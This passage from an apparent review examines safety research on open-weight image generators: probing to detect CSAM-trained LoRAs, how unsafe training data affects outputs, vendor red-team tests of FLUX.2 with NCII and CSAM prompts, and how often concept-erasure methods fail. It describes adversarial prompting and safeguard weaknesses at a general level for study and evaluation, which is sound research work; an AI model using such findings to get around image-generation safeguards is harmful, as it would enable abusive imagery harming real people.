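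A test on about 1,000 XL LoRAs from Civitai compared two methods of identifying adult LoRAs, a weight-based classifier and probing. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adult LoRA scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two methods began almost level, at 0.920 for the classifier and 0.924 for probing. But the adult LoRAs tended to make larger changes to the model, and the classifier had been using that difference as a shortcut. After the team removed the difference in size, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.832, while probing scored 0.943.

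The team neither trained nor possessed any CSAM LoRAs. Authorised organisations kept the files, and the team does not disclose how it gained access to them. There were far fewer LoRAs than in the first experiment. The last column of the table gives the lowest true detection rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence, calculated from the sample size.

| Base model | CSAM LoRAs tested | Detected | Harmless LoRAs wrongly flagged as CSAM | Lowest plausible detection rate |
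|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | All | Under 1% | 92% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | All | 4.2% | 96% |

Even these lower limits may be optimistic if several files came from the same maker, since those files would resemble one another. The FLUX.1 test used only four noise samples per file, compared with 512 for the other two models, which may explain its higher rate of false alarms. The classifier also flagged a few per cent of the adult LoRAs, but Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may have been trained on CSAM, so they can't all be counted as errors. They present the results as evidence that the groups are separable under these conditions, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

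False alarms would be a serious problem on a large site. Suppose users upload 100,000 LoRAs, of which 100 specialise in CSAM. If the method catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 1,100 files, and only one in eleven of those flags is correct. Staff could check a file's description and example pictures, or pass it to an authorised body, but they could not confirm a flag by generating images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a site that unknowingly stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it knows what the file is, so the site would have to decide whether a flag that is usually wrong counts as knowledge.

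Gaussian probing also targets only LoRAs trained directly on abuse material, so it may miss a harmful ability that appears only when a user combines several files or merges them into a model. It has not been shown to work on complete base models, which a developer would want to check before release. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only one way of disguising a file. They ask other researchers to look for more, but to report any weakness privately before publishing it.

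## 2025 and 2026: the newest families and what makes some less safe

Nearly all the experiments so far used Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, which came out between 2022 and 2024. Since November 2025, at least five companies have published weights for newer image models. The table gives the size of each image generator, excluding any separate text encoder.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Licence |
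|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Black Forest Labs | November 2025 | 32 billion | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Black Forest Labs | By February 2026 | 4 or 9 billion | Apache 2.0 (4 billion), non-commercial (9 billion) |
| Krea 2 | Krea | June 2026 | 12.9 billion | Krea calls it permissive |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | September 2026 | 7 billion | Research; commercial use needs a separate licence |
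| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | FLUX Kommunity License |
| Ming-Image-0.2-Design | Ant Group | November 2026 | 6 billion | MIT |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Nvidia | November 2026 | About 30 billion, 3 billion active at a time | Non-commercial research and evaluation |

The sizes of Krea 2, Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein come from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), and the Qwen licence from a September 2026 report on the news site gen-ai.news. According to *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (Faisal, 2026), Ant Group's model ranked highest among open-weight models on a public ranking in late November. The table does not include the newest FLUX model, which Black Forest Labs offers through an API and whose weights it licenses to companies. Its announcement, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026), does not announce a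 public download.

The licences differ in what they require of users. The smaller FLUX.2 [klein] models come under Apache 2.0, an ordinary software licence. Their model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists CSAM and NCII among the forbidden uses but states that nothing in the card changes the licence. The law still applies, but the list, unlike the similar one for Stable Diffusion 1, is not a licence condition. The terms for the 9-billion-parameter version require users to run content filters or review the images by hand, which the company only encourages for the smaller version.

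Hardware also limits who can study these models. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on consumer cards with 8 GB of memory, although full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per weight would take about 90 GB. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) that Nvidia's reference set-up for Nemotron-Labs-Image uses four data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each just to generate a picture. A university group could probably repeat the erasure experiments on FLUX 3 Image Klein but might struggle with Nemotron-Labs-Image.

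### Language models in place of CLIP

FLUX.2, Krea 2 and Nemotron-Labs-Image no longer read prompts with CLIP or T5, and their developers filtered the training images for quite different things.

| | FLUX.2 [dev] | Krea 2 | Nemotron-Labs-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it makes a picture | Rectified flow | Diffusion | One image token after another |
| What reads the prompt | Mistral Small 3.1 | Qwen3-VL | The network that also generates the picture |
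| What the developer filtered out of the training images | Nudity, pornography and known CSAM | Duplicates, AI-generated pictures and images that are hard to learn from | Watermarked and low-quality images, and captions that don't match |

Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3-VL are language models that can also interpret images. *Welcome FLUX.2*, by Xu, Gu and colleagues, describes Mistral as FLUX.2's only text encoder. A safety team therefore can't remove a concept from FLUX.2 by loading an edited CLIP encoder, and would have to edit a much larger language model or the image generator itself. *Welcome FLUX.3 Image Klein in Diffusers* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that FLUX 3 Image Klein keeps the flow-matching transformer of its predecessors. Methods that correct the velocity should therefore need less adaptation for that model.

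Nvidia's model is the furthest from Stable Diffusion. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A separate network, the tokenizer, learned to cut pictures into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and to replace each square with one of 196,560 fixed codes. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes 4,096 codes.
2. The generator, which Nvidia adapted from one of its language models, reads the prompt and predicts the codes one at a time.
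3. The tokenizer's decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

If x is the prompt and z₁ to z_T are the codes, the probability of a whole picture is

p(z | x) = Π_t p(z_t | x, z₁, …, z_{t−1})

There is no noise prediction here, so ESD's training target and the safety term of safe latent diffusion have nothing to act on. Preference training, on the other hand, becomes easier. The formula gives the probability of a finished picture directly, whereas Diffusion-DPO had to substitute the denoising error for it. Nvidia already trains the generator with GRPO, using the reward

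R = 0.7 × (match with the prompt) + 0.3 × (image quality)

Neither part scores safety, but a developer could add a third term to the sum without changing the method.

Nvidia also names its training data, which few developers have done since Stable Diffusion 2. For FLUX.2, for example, the European Open Source AI Index found neither a list of data sources nor any training code. About 326 million of Nemotron-Labs-Image's image-text pairs come from listed collections such as Conceptual 12M and WIT, so outsiders can search some of the sources for a concept. Z-Image, an open-weight model from Alibaba, generated another 48 million images, or 13% of the total. Nemotron-Labs-Image may therefore have learned some of Z-Image's tendencies, good or bad.

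Krea excluded AI-generated pictures because even a small share of them biased the model's output. The filters Krea lists for the first training stage include none for sexual or violent images. Lee (2026) argues in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that even an undesirable image can be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because the developer can later steer the model away from what it has learned to recognise. The argument comes from a discussion of image quality, where blur may be a fault or a deliberate effect. Whether it also holds for unsafe pictures depends on how much training on such pictures changes a model's output.

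### Unsafe rates have risen

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose*. Their opening chart covers open models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 and Z-Image, and the share of unsafe pictures tends to rise from one generation to the next. Nudity stayed fairly stable, but self-harm increased substantially.

This does not contradict FLUX.1's lower rate than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P prompts, since that test covered only nudity. Friedrich and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven rise. Most large developers filter sexual images out of their training data but pay less attention to other harms. Newer models also follow prompts better and produce more realistic pictures, so requests for unsafe content more often yield pictures that a classifier recognises as unsafe. These improvements would raise the measured rate even if the training data had not changed.

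A chart of finished models cannot separate these causes, because the models differ in nearly every way. The comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 had the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Seven training sets for one model

The main experiment therefore trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the training data. The model, PRX-1.2B, is a rectified-flow transformer with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma. Each run lasted 100,000 steps at 512 × 512 pixels, with 256 images per step.

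Friedrich and colleagues first labeled 7.94 million training images with LlavaGuard, a classifier that several of them had helped develop. It sorts unsafe images into nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity, weapons or drugs, self-harm and disasters. It flagged 96,000 images, or 1.2%. To set the share of unsafe images, the team removed or repeated the flagged ones, then trained a model on each resulting dataset.

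Each model generated one picture for each of 10,000 prompts. 1,000 of the prompts were safe, and the other 9,000 were meant to elicit unsafe content, with 1,000 for each of nine categories. LlavaGuard classified the pictures. The last column of the table shows the rate after further training on harmless pictures.

| Condition | Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs | After harmless fine-tuning |
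|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| C0 (original data) | 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| C2 | 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| C3 | 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| C4 | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| C5 | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
| C6 | 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |

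In the four large training sets, more unsafe images led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. Increasing the share of unsafe training images from zero to 1.2% raised the rate of unsafe outputs by 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Removing half of the unsafe images from a heavily contaminated dataset would therefore achieve very little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few per cent.

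The paper describes this with a saturating curve,

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ/(1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

where p is the unsafe share of the training data in per cent and q the unsafe share of the outputs. At p = 1.2 the fraction is one half, so the curve gives 21.9%, and however large p becomes it stays below about 27%. The curve fits well (R² = 0.94), but the fit is weak evidence for this particular shape. The seven conditions contain only four different values of p, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can pass close to almost any four rising points.

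About two thirds of the increase from C1 to C0 came from sexual content and nudity, which together rose from 5.1% to 7.7% of all outputs. Hate and self-harm showed no significant trend over the seven conditions. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on images of nudity or wounds to generate them properly, whereas a humiliating scene may consist of ordinary people and objects. A data filter can remove images of nudity or wounds, but it can remove much less of what a model needs to generate a humiliating scene.

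Removing the unsafe images had little measurable effect on output quality. The FID was 28.1 without them and 27.9 with them, and the CLIP scores were nearly equal. This filter discarded only about one image in eighty, so the result may not hold for a strict filter like the one for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which also removed many harmless pictures of people.

The paper's 21 training runs took about 2,600 GPU-hours in total, compared with 150,000 (on older GPUs) for Stable Diffusion 1. Many university groups can now test a safety measure by training from scratch, at least for small models. Researchers can apply for access to the paper's models, labels and generated pictures.

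### Share or number?

Doubling the size of a dataset while keeping the unsafe share the same also doubles the number of unsafe images. Conditions C4 to C6 test whether the share or the number affects how often a model produces unsafe outputs. C0 has eight times as many unsafe images as C4 but the same unsafe share, and their rates of unsafe output do not differ significantly. C0 and C6 contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but these make up a larger share of C6, which produces far more unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that above about a million training images, only the share matters.

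The evidence supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because the share of unsafe images and the total number of times the model trained on them always rose together. Every run processed 100,000 × 256 = 25.6 million images, so runs with smaller datasets repeated each image more often. The model trained on each of the 96,000 unsafe images in C0 about three times and on each of the 1,200 in C5 about 256 times, for a total of about 310,000 in both runs. In C6, the total was about 2.5 million.

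The experiment shows that the number of *different* unsafe images matters little, since a few images repeated many times do as much harm as many images repeated a few times. It does not show whether a longer run, in which unsafe images appear more times but make up the same share of the training data, would make a model less safe. Commercial models train for much longer than these did, so the rule that a fixed filtering percentage works equally well at any scale still needs testing.

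### How firm the numbers are

Most conditions had only one training run. For C0 and C1, Friedrich and colleagues trained five models per condition, each from a different random seed, and generated five sets of pictures from every model. C0 averaged 21.8% and varied little. C1 averaged 17.7%, but individual results ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The 16.6% in the main table is therefore a rough estimate, and small differences between conditions with a single run, such as the 0.9 points between C2 and C3, may be due to chance.

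For both conditions, the first row of the published results grid has exactly the same numbers as the first column, although they describe different models and different pictures. This looks like a copying error. Without that row and column, the averages are 21.7% and 17.9%, so the main finding still holds.

All three sources of training pictures (FLUX-generated images, FLUX-Reason-6M and Midjourney-v6) consist of images generated by other models. The paper calls 1.2% the "natural" level of contamination, and an appendix treats it as typical of uncurated web data, but it reflects what those generators and their users produced. Web data could contain a larger share of unsafe images, and those images could be more extreme or more varied within each kind. The experiment is still a fair test of what happens when the share changes, but the size of the effects may well differ for a model trained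 on photographs from the web.

### Safe and unsafe prompts

On the 1,000 safe prompts, each model produced between 5 and 15 unsafe pictures. These counts had no relation to the training data, and the model with the most unsafe training images produced the fewest. The whole effect came from the other 9,000 prompts, where the rate of unsafe pictures rose from 18.3% in C1 to 22.8% in C0 and 28.2% in C2.

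Friedrich and colleagues describe the effect as "exclusively adversarial" and invisible to normal users. But they also note that a substantial part of their prompts came from sites such as Civitai and reflect what real users write. Some of the "adversarial" prompts are therefore ordinary requests for unsafe pictures rather than attempts to get round a safeguard. Many prompts in I2P fall between normal and adversarial because they look harmless but often lead to unsafe images, and the test has no separate result for them.

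The same split undermines the paper's figure of a "17-fold amplification" from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs. Nine tenths of the prompts asked for something unsafe, so the share of unsafe outputs would have been far higher than the share of unsafe training images in any case. Even C1, which had no flagged images in its training data, produced 16.6% unsafe outputs.

### Three text encoders

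A model trained on no flagged images still often produces unsafe ones. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that the cause was the text encoder, which had learned what unsafe words mean from its own web data. They retrained the model with CLIP and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained in 2024 to remove sexual, violent and similar concepts. They evaluated the outputs with four classifiers.

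| Text encoder | Unsafe share of training images | LlavaGuard | LlamaGuard 3 | ShieldGemma 2 | Stable Diffusion's checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 0% | 16.6% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| T5-Gemma | 1.2% | 20.6% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% |
| CLIP | 0% | 14.7% | 7.7% | 17.2% | 9.2% |
| CLIP | 1.2% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 20.7% | 11.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| SafeCLIP | 1.2% | 13.0% | 6.2% | 14.4% | 7.9% |

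With every encoder, all four classifiers flagged more pictures as unsafe after training on unfiltered data than on filtered data, and all four flagged SafeCLIP's pictures least often. The difference between T5-Gemma and ordinary CLIP could be chance, given how much C1 varied between runs. SafeCLIP's 9.6% is less likely to be chance, because it is lower than every C1 result with T5-Gemma. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data also did better than T5-Gemma with filtered data, so the choice of encoder had at least as much effect as the filter.

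SafeCLIP did badly in earlier tests by Yousaf and colleagues, who swapped it into the already trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. That model's denoiser had been trained with ordinary CLIP vectors, whereas the image model here was trained with SafeCLIP's from the start. Its CLIP score was only slightly lower than with ordinary CLIP (0.252 against 0.258), and its FID was about the same. A question-based test like TIFA would show more reliably whether SafeCLIP worsens results on ordinary prompts.

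A developer has to choose the encoder before the main training begins, so this is a poor remedy for existing models. FLUX.2 and Krea 2 would need a safety-trained version of a large language model as the encoder. Nemotron-Labs-Image has no separate encoder to replace.

The encoder probably does not explain all the remaining unsafe outputs. With SafeCLIP, 9.6% of outputs were still unsafe. The "0%" means only that LlavaGuard flagged none of the training images, and other classifiers would have flagged some.

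### How far the classifiers disagree

The paper compares LlavaGuard's labels with those of the other three classifiers on a sample of training images. ShieldGemma agreed with LlavaGuard on 70.4% of them, Stable Diffusion's checker on 64.5% and LlamaGuard on 62.2%. The published kappa values (0.407, 0.289 and 0.243) imply that chance agreement would be 50%, so LlamaGuard's agreement was only about 12 percentage points above chance. The 50% figure also suggests that the team chose a sample in which LlavaGuard had flagged about half the images.

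Some of this disagreement arises because the classifiers define unsafe content differently. Stable Diffusion's checker tests only for sexual content, so it should pass a picture of a gun that LlavaGuard flags. The checker's rate of 9.2% for C1 and ShieldGemma's 19.3% may both be correct by their own definitions. All four classifiers agree on the direction of every comparison in the encoder test, even though their absolute rates differ by a factor of two or more. The finding that the filter helped is therefore much more reliable than any specific rate of unsafe outputs, such as 16.6%.

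### Harmless fine-tuning again

After training, developers usually refine a model on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues refined seven models on about 3,100 images from Alchemist, a public collection. None of the four classifiers had flagged any of these images as unsafe, yet the unsafe rate rose in all seven models, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

C1, the model with the cleanest data, rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Its advantage over C0 shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, so fine-tuning removed most of the filter's benefit. The four large datasets kept their order, but C5 moved from fourth-lowest to the highest rate, although the paper states that the order of the conditions stayed the same.

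Alam and colleagues had already seen safety edits weaken during harmless fine-tuning. Here the models had no safety edits to lose, so the cause must be different. Friedrich and colleagues think fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, including on unsafe prompts, which would match their explanation for the rise across model generations. The training was unusually intensive, though. At 256 images per step for 20,000 steps, the model was trained on each picture about 1,650 times, and less training might have done less harm. Even a developer who filters the data carefully would be wise to measure the finished model, not just the model from the first training stage.

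Making the model larger had little effect. A version with 3.6 billion parameters produced 16.3% unsafe outputs on the filtered data and 19.7% on the original data, close to the smaller model's results. Size alone does not seem to explain why newer models score worse, at least over this range.

### Black Forest Labs' own tests

Friedrich works at both Black Forest Labs and TU Darmstadt, and the company supplied some of the computing power for *No Safe Dose*. Three months before that paper, the company published *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which gives a much more favourable picture of its own models. *Capable, Open, and Safe* reports that the five open-weight FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many "vulnerabilities" as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

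The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to run about 3,800 prompts designed to elicit NCII or CSAM. The testers needed only the ability to enter prompts and upload pictures. Some prompts asked for a new image and others for a change to an existing one. People rather than classifiers labelled the outputs. They labelled an image as potential NCII only if it showed an identifiable person in a state of undress. For potential CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features.

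Before releasing FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs removed nude and pornographic images from the training data, used the IWF's records to remove known CSAM, and then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress the abuses that testers had produced. This fine-tuning reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The small [klein] models, which the company expects most people to run at home, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

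The before-and-after figure is the stronger of the two results because it compares versions of the same model. But Cinder had also tested intermediate versions, and Black Forest Labs had used the findings to decide what to train against, so the final test may have contained the kinds of request that FLUX.2 had been trained to resist. Rival models had no such preparation, which could explain part of the tenfold gap. Black Forest Labs also publishes the rates only relative to the worst performer, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. A tenfold gap could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%, which would call for different release decisions.

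Few outside researchers could lawfully repeat the CSAM part of the test. They also can't run its harmless equivalent, because the prompts are not public.

The tests did not cover fine-tuning or LoRAs, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges. The company expects its safeguards to make abuse require more skill, data and computing power. This is plausible, since a model that has seen little nudity must first learn to draw it, but published evidence on tampering gives little reason to expect a large obstacle. Black Forest Labs also publishes base versions of [klein] specifically for fine-tuning. People who retrain weights or share the results cannot infer much about the retrained model from a low rate in Cinder's test.

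### Two definitions of unsafe

FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein] both appear on the chart of rising unsafe rates in *No Safe Dose*, but both did well in Cinder's test. The two results are compatible because they measure different things.

A newer model can be less safe than an older one on one test and safer on another. Suppose each receives 1,000 prompts for violence, drugs, self-harm, nudity and other unsafe content. The older model draws 200 of these scenes well enough for LlavaGuard to flag them, and the newer one draws 300. Suppose each also receives 1,000 requests for sexual images of identifiable people, and the older model complies 50 times and the newer one 4 times. The newer model is 50% worse on the first test and more than ten times better on the second. LlavaGuard's nudity category covers a picture of an invented nude adult, but such a picture is not non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII),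 which requires a recognisable person.

The comparisons also use different reference models. *No Safe Dose* compares FLUX.2 with its predecessors, while Cinder compared it with other recent models. A model could do worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and better than HunyuanImage 3.0 on the same test.

Friedrich and colleagues similarly write that a developer that concentrates on illegal content may have strengthened its safeguards and still score badly under a broader classification. This argument is convenient for Friedrich's employer, but it is correct. They also write that many developers disclose so little about their safeguards that nobody can assume they do enough. Neither study establishes whether FLUX.2 is suitable for a school or a children's app, because Cinder's test left out gore and self-harm, while LlavaGuard's overall rate combines them with pictures of disasters that a news site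 might legitimately want.

### Models that understand more

If better comprehension makes models less safe, models built on language models should score worse on safety than older diffusion models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compares two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal language models that can generate images: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. Each model generated ten images per prompt for 1,184 prompts, with all external filters off. A commercial moderation service, the classifier that had best matched human labels, classified the images.

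The two diffusion models had lower unsafe rates on all five sets of prompts. On 30 long, descriptive prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced unsafe images 28% of the time and Turbo 20%, compared with 30% for TokenFlow and 61% for Janus Pro. On a Chinese translation of those prompts, neither diffusion model produced any unsafe images, while Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U did 18% to 24% of the time.

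The diffusion models' record is less impressive than it looks, because many of their images were garbled or showed scraps of the prompt as lettering. The researchers took 50 slangy, complicated prompts from the forum 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. None of the five language models exceeded 5.5% on either set. The moderation service rated 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

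So the diffusion model mostly failed to follow these requests rather than refusing them as unsafe, and it failed nearly as often on innocent requests. If four fifths of a model's pictures are unrecognisable, its unsafe-image rate cannot exceed about 20%, even if every remaining picture is unsafe. Also reporting the rate among recognisable pictures would remove most of this advantage.

The 50 prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the damage rate on everyday requests is surely much lower. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether generating tokens is less safe than removing noise, because the two groups of models also differ in how they read the prompt. FLUX.2 and Krea 2 combine diffusion with a language model as text encoder. If poor comprehension kept Stable Diffusion 3.5's rates down, these newer diffusion models have probably lost that accidental protection, and any safety they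 have must come from their training data, later safety training or filters.

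## How repeatable and how representative the results have been

Researchers who test safety methods on open-weight models usually assume that others can repeat the experiment and that they can learn something about image generators in general from its result. Published weights make the experiment easier to repeat, but they keep only the model the same. The table shows how often four tests flagged images that unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts.

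| Test | Judge | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (HiRM) | NudeNet | 17.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues (*T2I-RiskyPrompt*) | A pornography detector or Q16, depending on the category | 33.6% |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion* | NudeNet and Q16 together | 39% |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1* | Q16 | 48.9% |

All four figures may be correct, because the judges' criteria differ and Zhang and colleagues used only 3,270 of I2P's 4,703 prompts, those in categories it shares with other collections. But a safety method that left 20% of images flagged would look useless compared with the first figure and excellent compared with the last.

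### Settings that change the result

Two recent papers used version 1.4 with these settings:

| | Shi and colleagues (*SAE-Audit*) | Zhang and colleagues (*T2I-RiskyPrompt*) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | DDIM | Not listed |
| Steps | 50 | 50 |
| Guidance | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Images per prompt | 10 | 2 |
| What the rate counts | Images | Prompts with at least one risky image |
| Judge | Several detectors, with thresholds from 0.25 to 0.951 | A vision-language model that is told what to look for |

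Leaving out the sampler matters because the same seed reproduces an image only if the later calculations are also the same. DDIM in its usual form adds no noise after the start, while some other samplers add new noise at every step. The configuration file published with version 1.4 selects a different sampler, PNDM, so a reader who keeps the default may not be using the sampler that produced the published figures.

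Guidance strength can change how strong an edit appears. In the earlier ESD example, the edited model predicts 0.10 with the concept's name and 0.20 without it. Guidance combines these into −0.55 at a strength of 7.5 but only −0.10 at a strength of 3, so the same edited weights push away from the concept much harder at 7.5. Lowering the strength from 7.5 to 7.0 changes the result much less.

*CE-SDWV* (2025), which describes another erasure method, takes the seed for each prompt from the dataset. This makes the starting noise repeatable, but with only one seed per prompt, readers cannot tell how much of the outcome is due to chance.

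The detection threshold depends on the concept. Shi and colleagues set the bicycle threshold at 0.6 because their detector gave pictures of motorcycles scores of up to 0.41 for "bicycle". They set the truck threshold at 0.7 because pictures of cars scored up to 0.52 for "truck". A single threshold of 0.5 would have counted some cars as trucks.

Some judges miss most images in some categories. When Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on images that people had marked as risky, Q16 recognised 88.5% of the bloody images and 10.5% of the sexually explicit ones, while the pornography detector recognised 2.2% and 97.8% respectively. A small vision-language model recognised 71.0% on average when given a general definition of each category, and 91.8% when given a description of the risky element in each image. But the test contained only risky images, so a judge that always answered "yes" would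 have scored 100%.

### A minimal protocol

A stranger could repeat an erasure test if the paper did the following.

1. **Identify the weights.** Give the repository, the version and a checksum of the base model's files. Publish the edited weights where this is lawful and safe.
2. **Describe the edit completely.** Give the code version, the exact words erased, their replacements, the list of protected concepts, the layers changed, the number of steps and the learning rate.
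3. **Fix the prompts.** List every prompt, including those for related and unrelated concepts, and explain any exclusions. If the list is dangerous to publish, give it to vetted researchers.
4. **Fix the generation.** State the sampler, steps, guidance, image size, numerical precision, software versions and seeds, and whether a safety checker or negative prompt was active. Create the starting noise on the processor rather than the graphics card, because the same seed can give different noise on the two.
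5. **Run the original model too**, with the same prompts and seeds, and report how often it draws the concept.
6. **Fix the judge before the test.** Name the classifier, its version, its labels and its threshold, and choose the threshold on separate images. State whether the rate counts images or prompts.
7. **Have people check a random sample** from each model without knowing which model made which image.
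8. **Repeat the edit** with several training seeds if it involves training, and report every concept separately, including failures.
9. **Include a negative prompt as a baseline**, and measure the damage to other images.

The margin of error should reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of images. If an edited model draws the concept in 25% of 200 independent images, the 95% margin is about 6 percentage points either way. But 200 images often come from 20 prompts with ten seeds each. If all ten images from a prompt tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be closer to 19 points.

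### Re-checking published methods

Before trying to recover erased concepts, Shi and colleagues checked whether the erasure had worked. They tested each of their 78 edited copies of version 1.4 (six methods for each of 13 concepts) with 20 prompts and ten seeds per prompt. In 21% of these 15,600 tests, both the original model and the edited copy generated the concept.

The 21% failure rate includes uninformative units, mostly ones where the original model had not drawn the concept or the detector also reacted to a matched picture without it. Among the usable units, the rate was about 25%. The next table gives each method's average over the 13 concepts, calculated from the published rates.

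| Method | Concept still drawn, average | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 13% | 1% (bicycle, nudity) | 66% (Van Gogh) |
| UCE | 16% | 2% (Pikachu) | 33% (Seurat) |
| ESD-u | 18% | 1% (Kirchner) | 40% (Spider-Man) |
| ESD-x | 23% | 1% (Monet) | 39% (bicycle) |
| SDErasure | 31% | 1% (Monet) | 64% (nudity) |
| SPEED | 47% | 7% (Pikachu) | 92% (Van Gogh) |

Each method nearly succeeded on at least one concept and failed badly on another, so a paper that tests three or four concepts can get almost any result, depending on which ones it tests. In an earlier comparison by Sun and colleagues, SPEED left only 5.2% of erased celebrities recognisable, but these 13 concepts include no celebrities.

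Some of the failures may be due to the test setup rather than the methods. Shi and colleagues used each method's own code, but some of their settings differ from those in the original papers. They trained ESD for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, where the original used 1,000 steps at half that rate. They limited SDErasure to cross-attention, although its developers also report editing all attention layers for explicit content, and it failed most often on nudity. The cut-off for "still drawn" was also looser than the one in the recovery tests. The 21% is a fair estimate of what a competent outsider might get from the released code, but it probably makes the methods look worse than they would if their developers tuned them.

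Two independent benchmarks of version 1.4 disagree even more. Chen, Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror. Zhang and colleagues tested nine on similar categories. The last column gives the fall in their average rate for pornography, violence and disturbing content.

| Method | Reduction, Chen and colleagues | Reduction, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safe latent diffusion | 91.8% | 44% |
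| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 38% |
| MACE | 33.5% | 88% |
| UCE | 26.1% | 33% |

The first benchmark's results support choosing a run-time method, while the second's support choosing MACE. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their prompts to ask for the content clearly, and they counted a prompt as risky if either of its two images was risky. Both choices make the test harder for a method that only weakens the request. The clearest example is explicit pornography, where the negative prompt reduced the rate only from 97.6% to 85.9%. The keywords given to each method also differed. In both benchmarks, MACE damaged image quality more than the other three methods did.

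When Zhang and colleagues applied RECE and SafetyDPO (the earlier name of AlignGuard) to new tasks involving cartoon characters and political figures, training collapsed and left unusable models. SafetyDPO's official checkpoint for sexual and violent content had worked, so a published checkpoint lets others confirm a result but doesn't show that they can train the method successfully on other content.

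*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library that tests twelve erasure methods on nine measures under shared conditions, along with a public ranking for nudity erasure. A common library removes many accidental differences between papers, but if its settings suit one method poorly, every paper that uses them will have the same flaw.

### Withdrawn data and weights

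Repeating an experiment also requires its materials to stay available. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries in LAION-5B that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION removed 2,236 links using lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and other organisations, and the cleaned version has about 5.5 billion entries.

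For eight months, researchers had no official copy to search for the source of a generated image. This mattered a great deal for work on memorisation, which has to compare outputs with training images, but little for erasure tests, which need only the model. The cleaned list is nearly complete, but it contains only links to images, some of which have since disappeared from the web. Cleaning the list also did not change models already trained on the old one.

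Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face that same August. Other users had already copied it, and a community mirror on the site still offers the weights. Version 1.4 stayed in CompVis' own repository. Researchers have kept using 1.5, including Alam and colleagues in 2025 and Suriyakumar and colleagues in 2026. However, older scripts that load the model from Runway's address fail until someone updates it, and readers have to trust that a copy is identical to the original unless the paper gave a checksum.

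### Why researchers still use version 1.4

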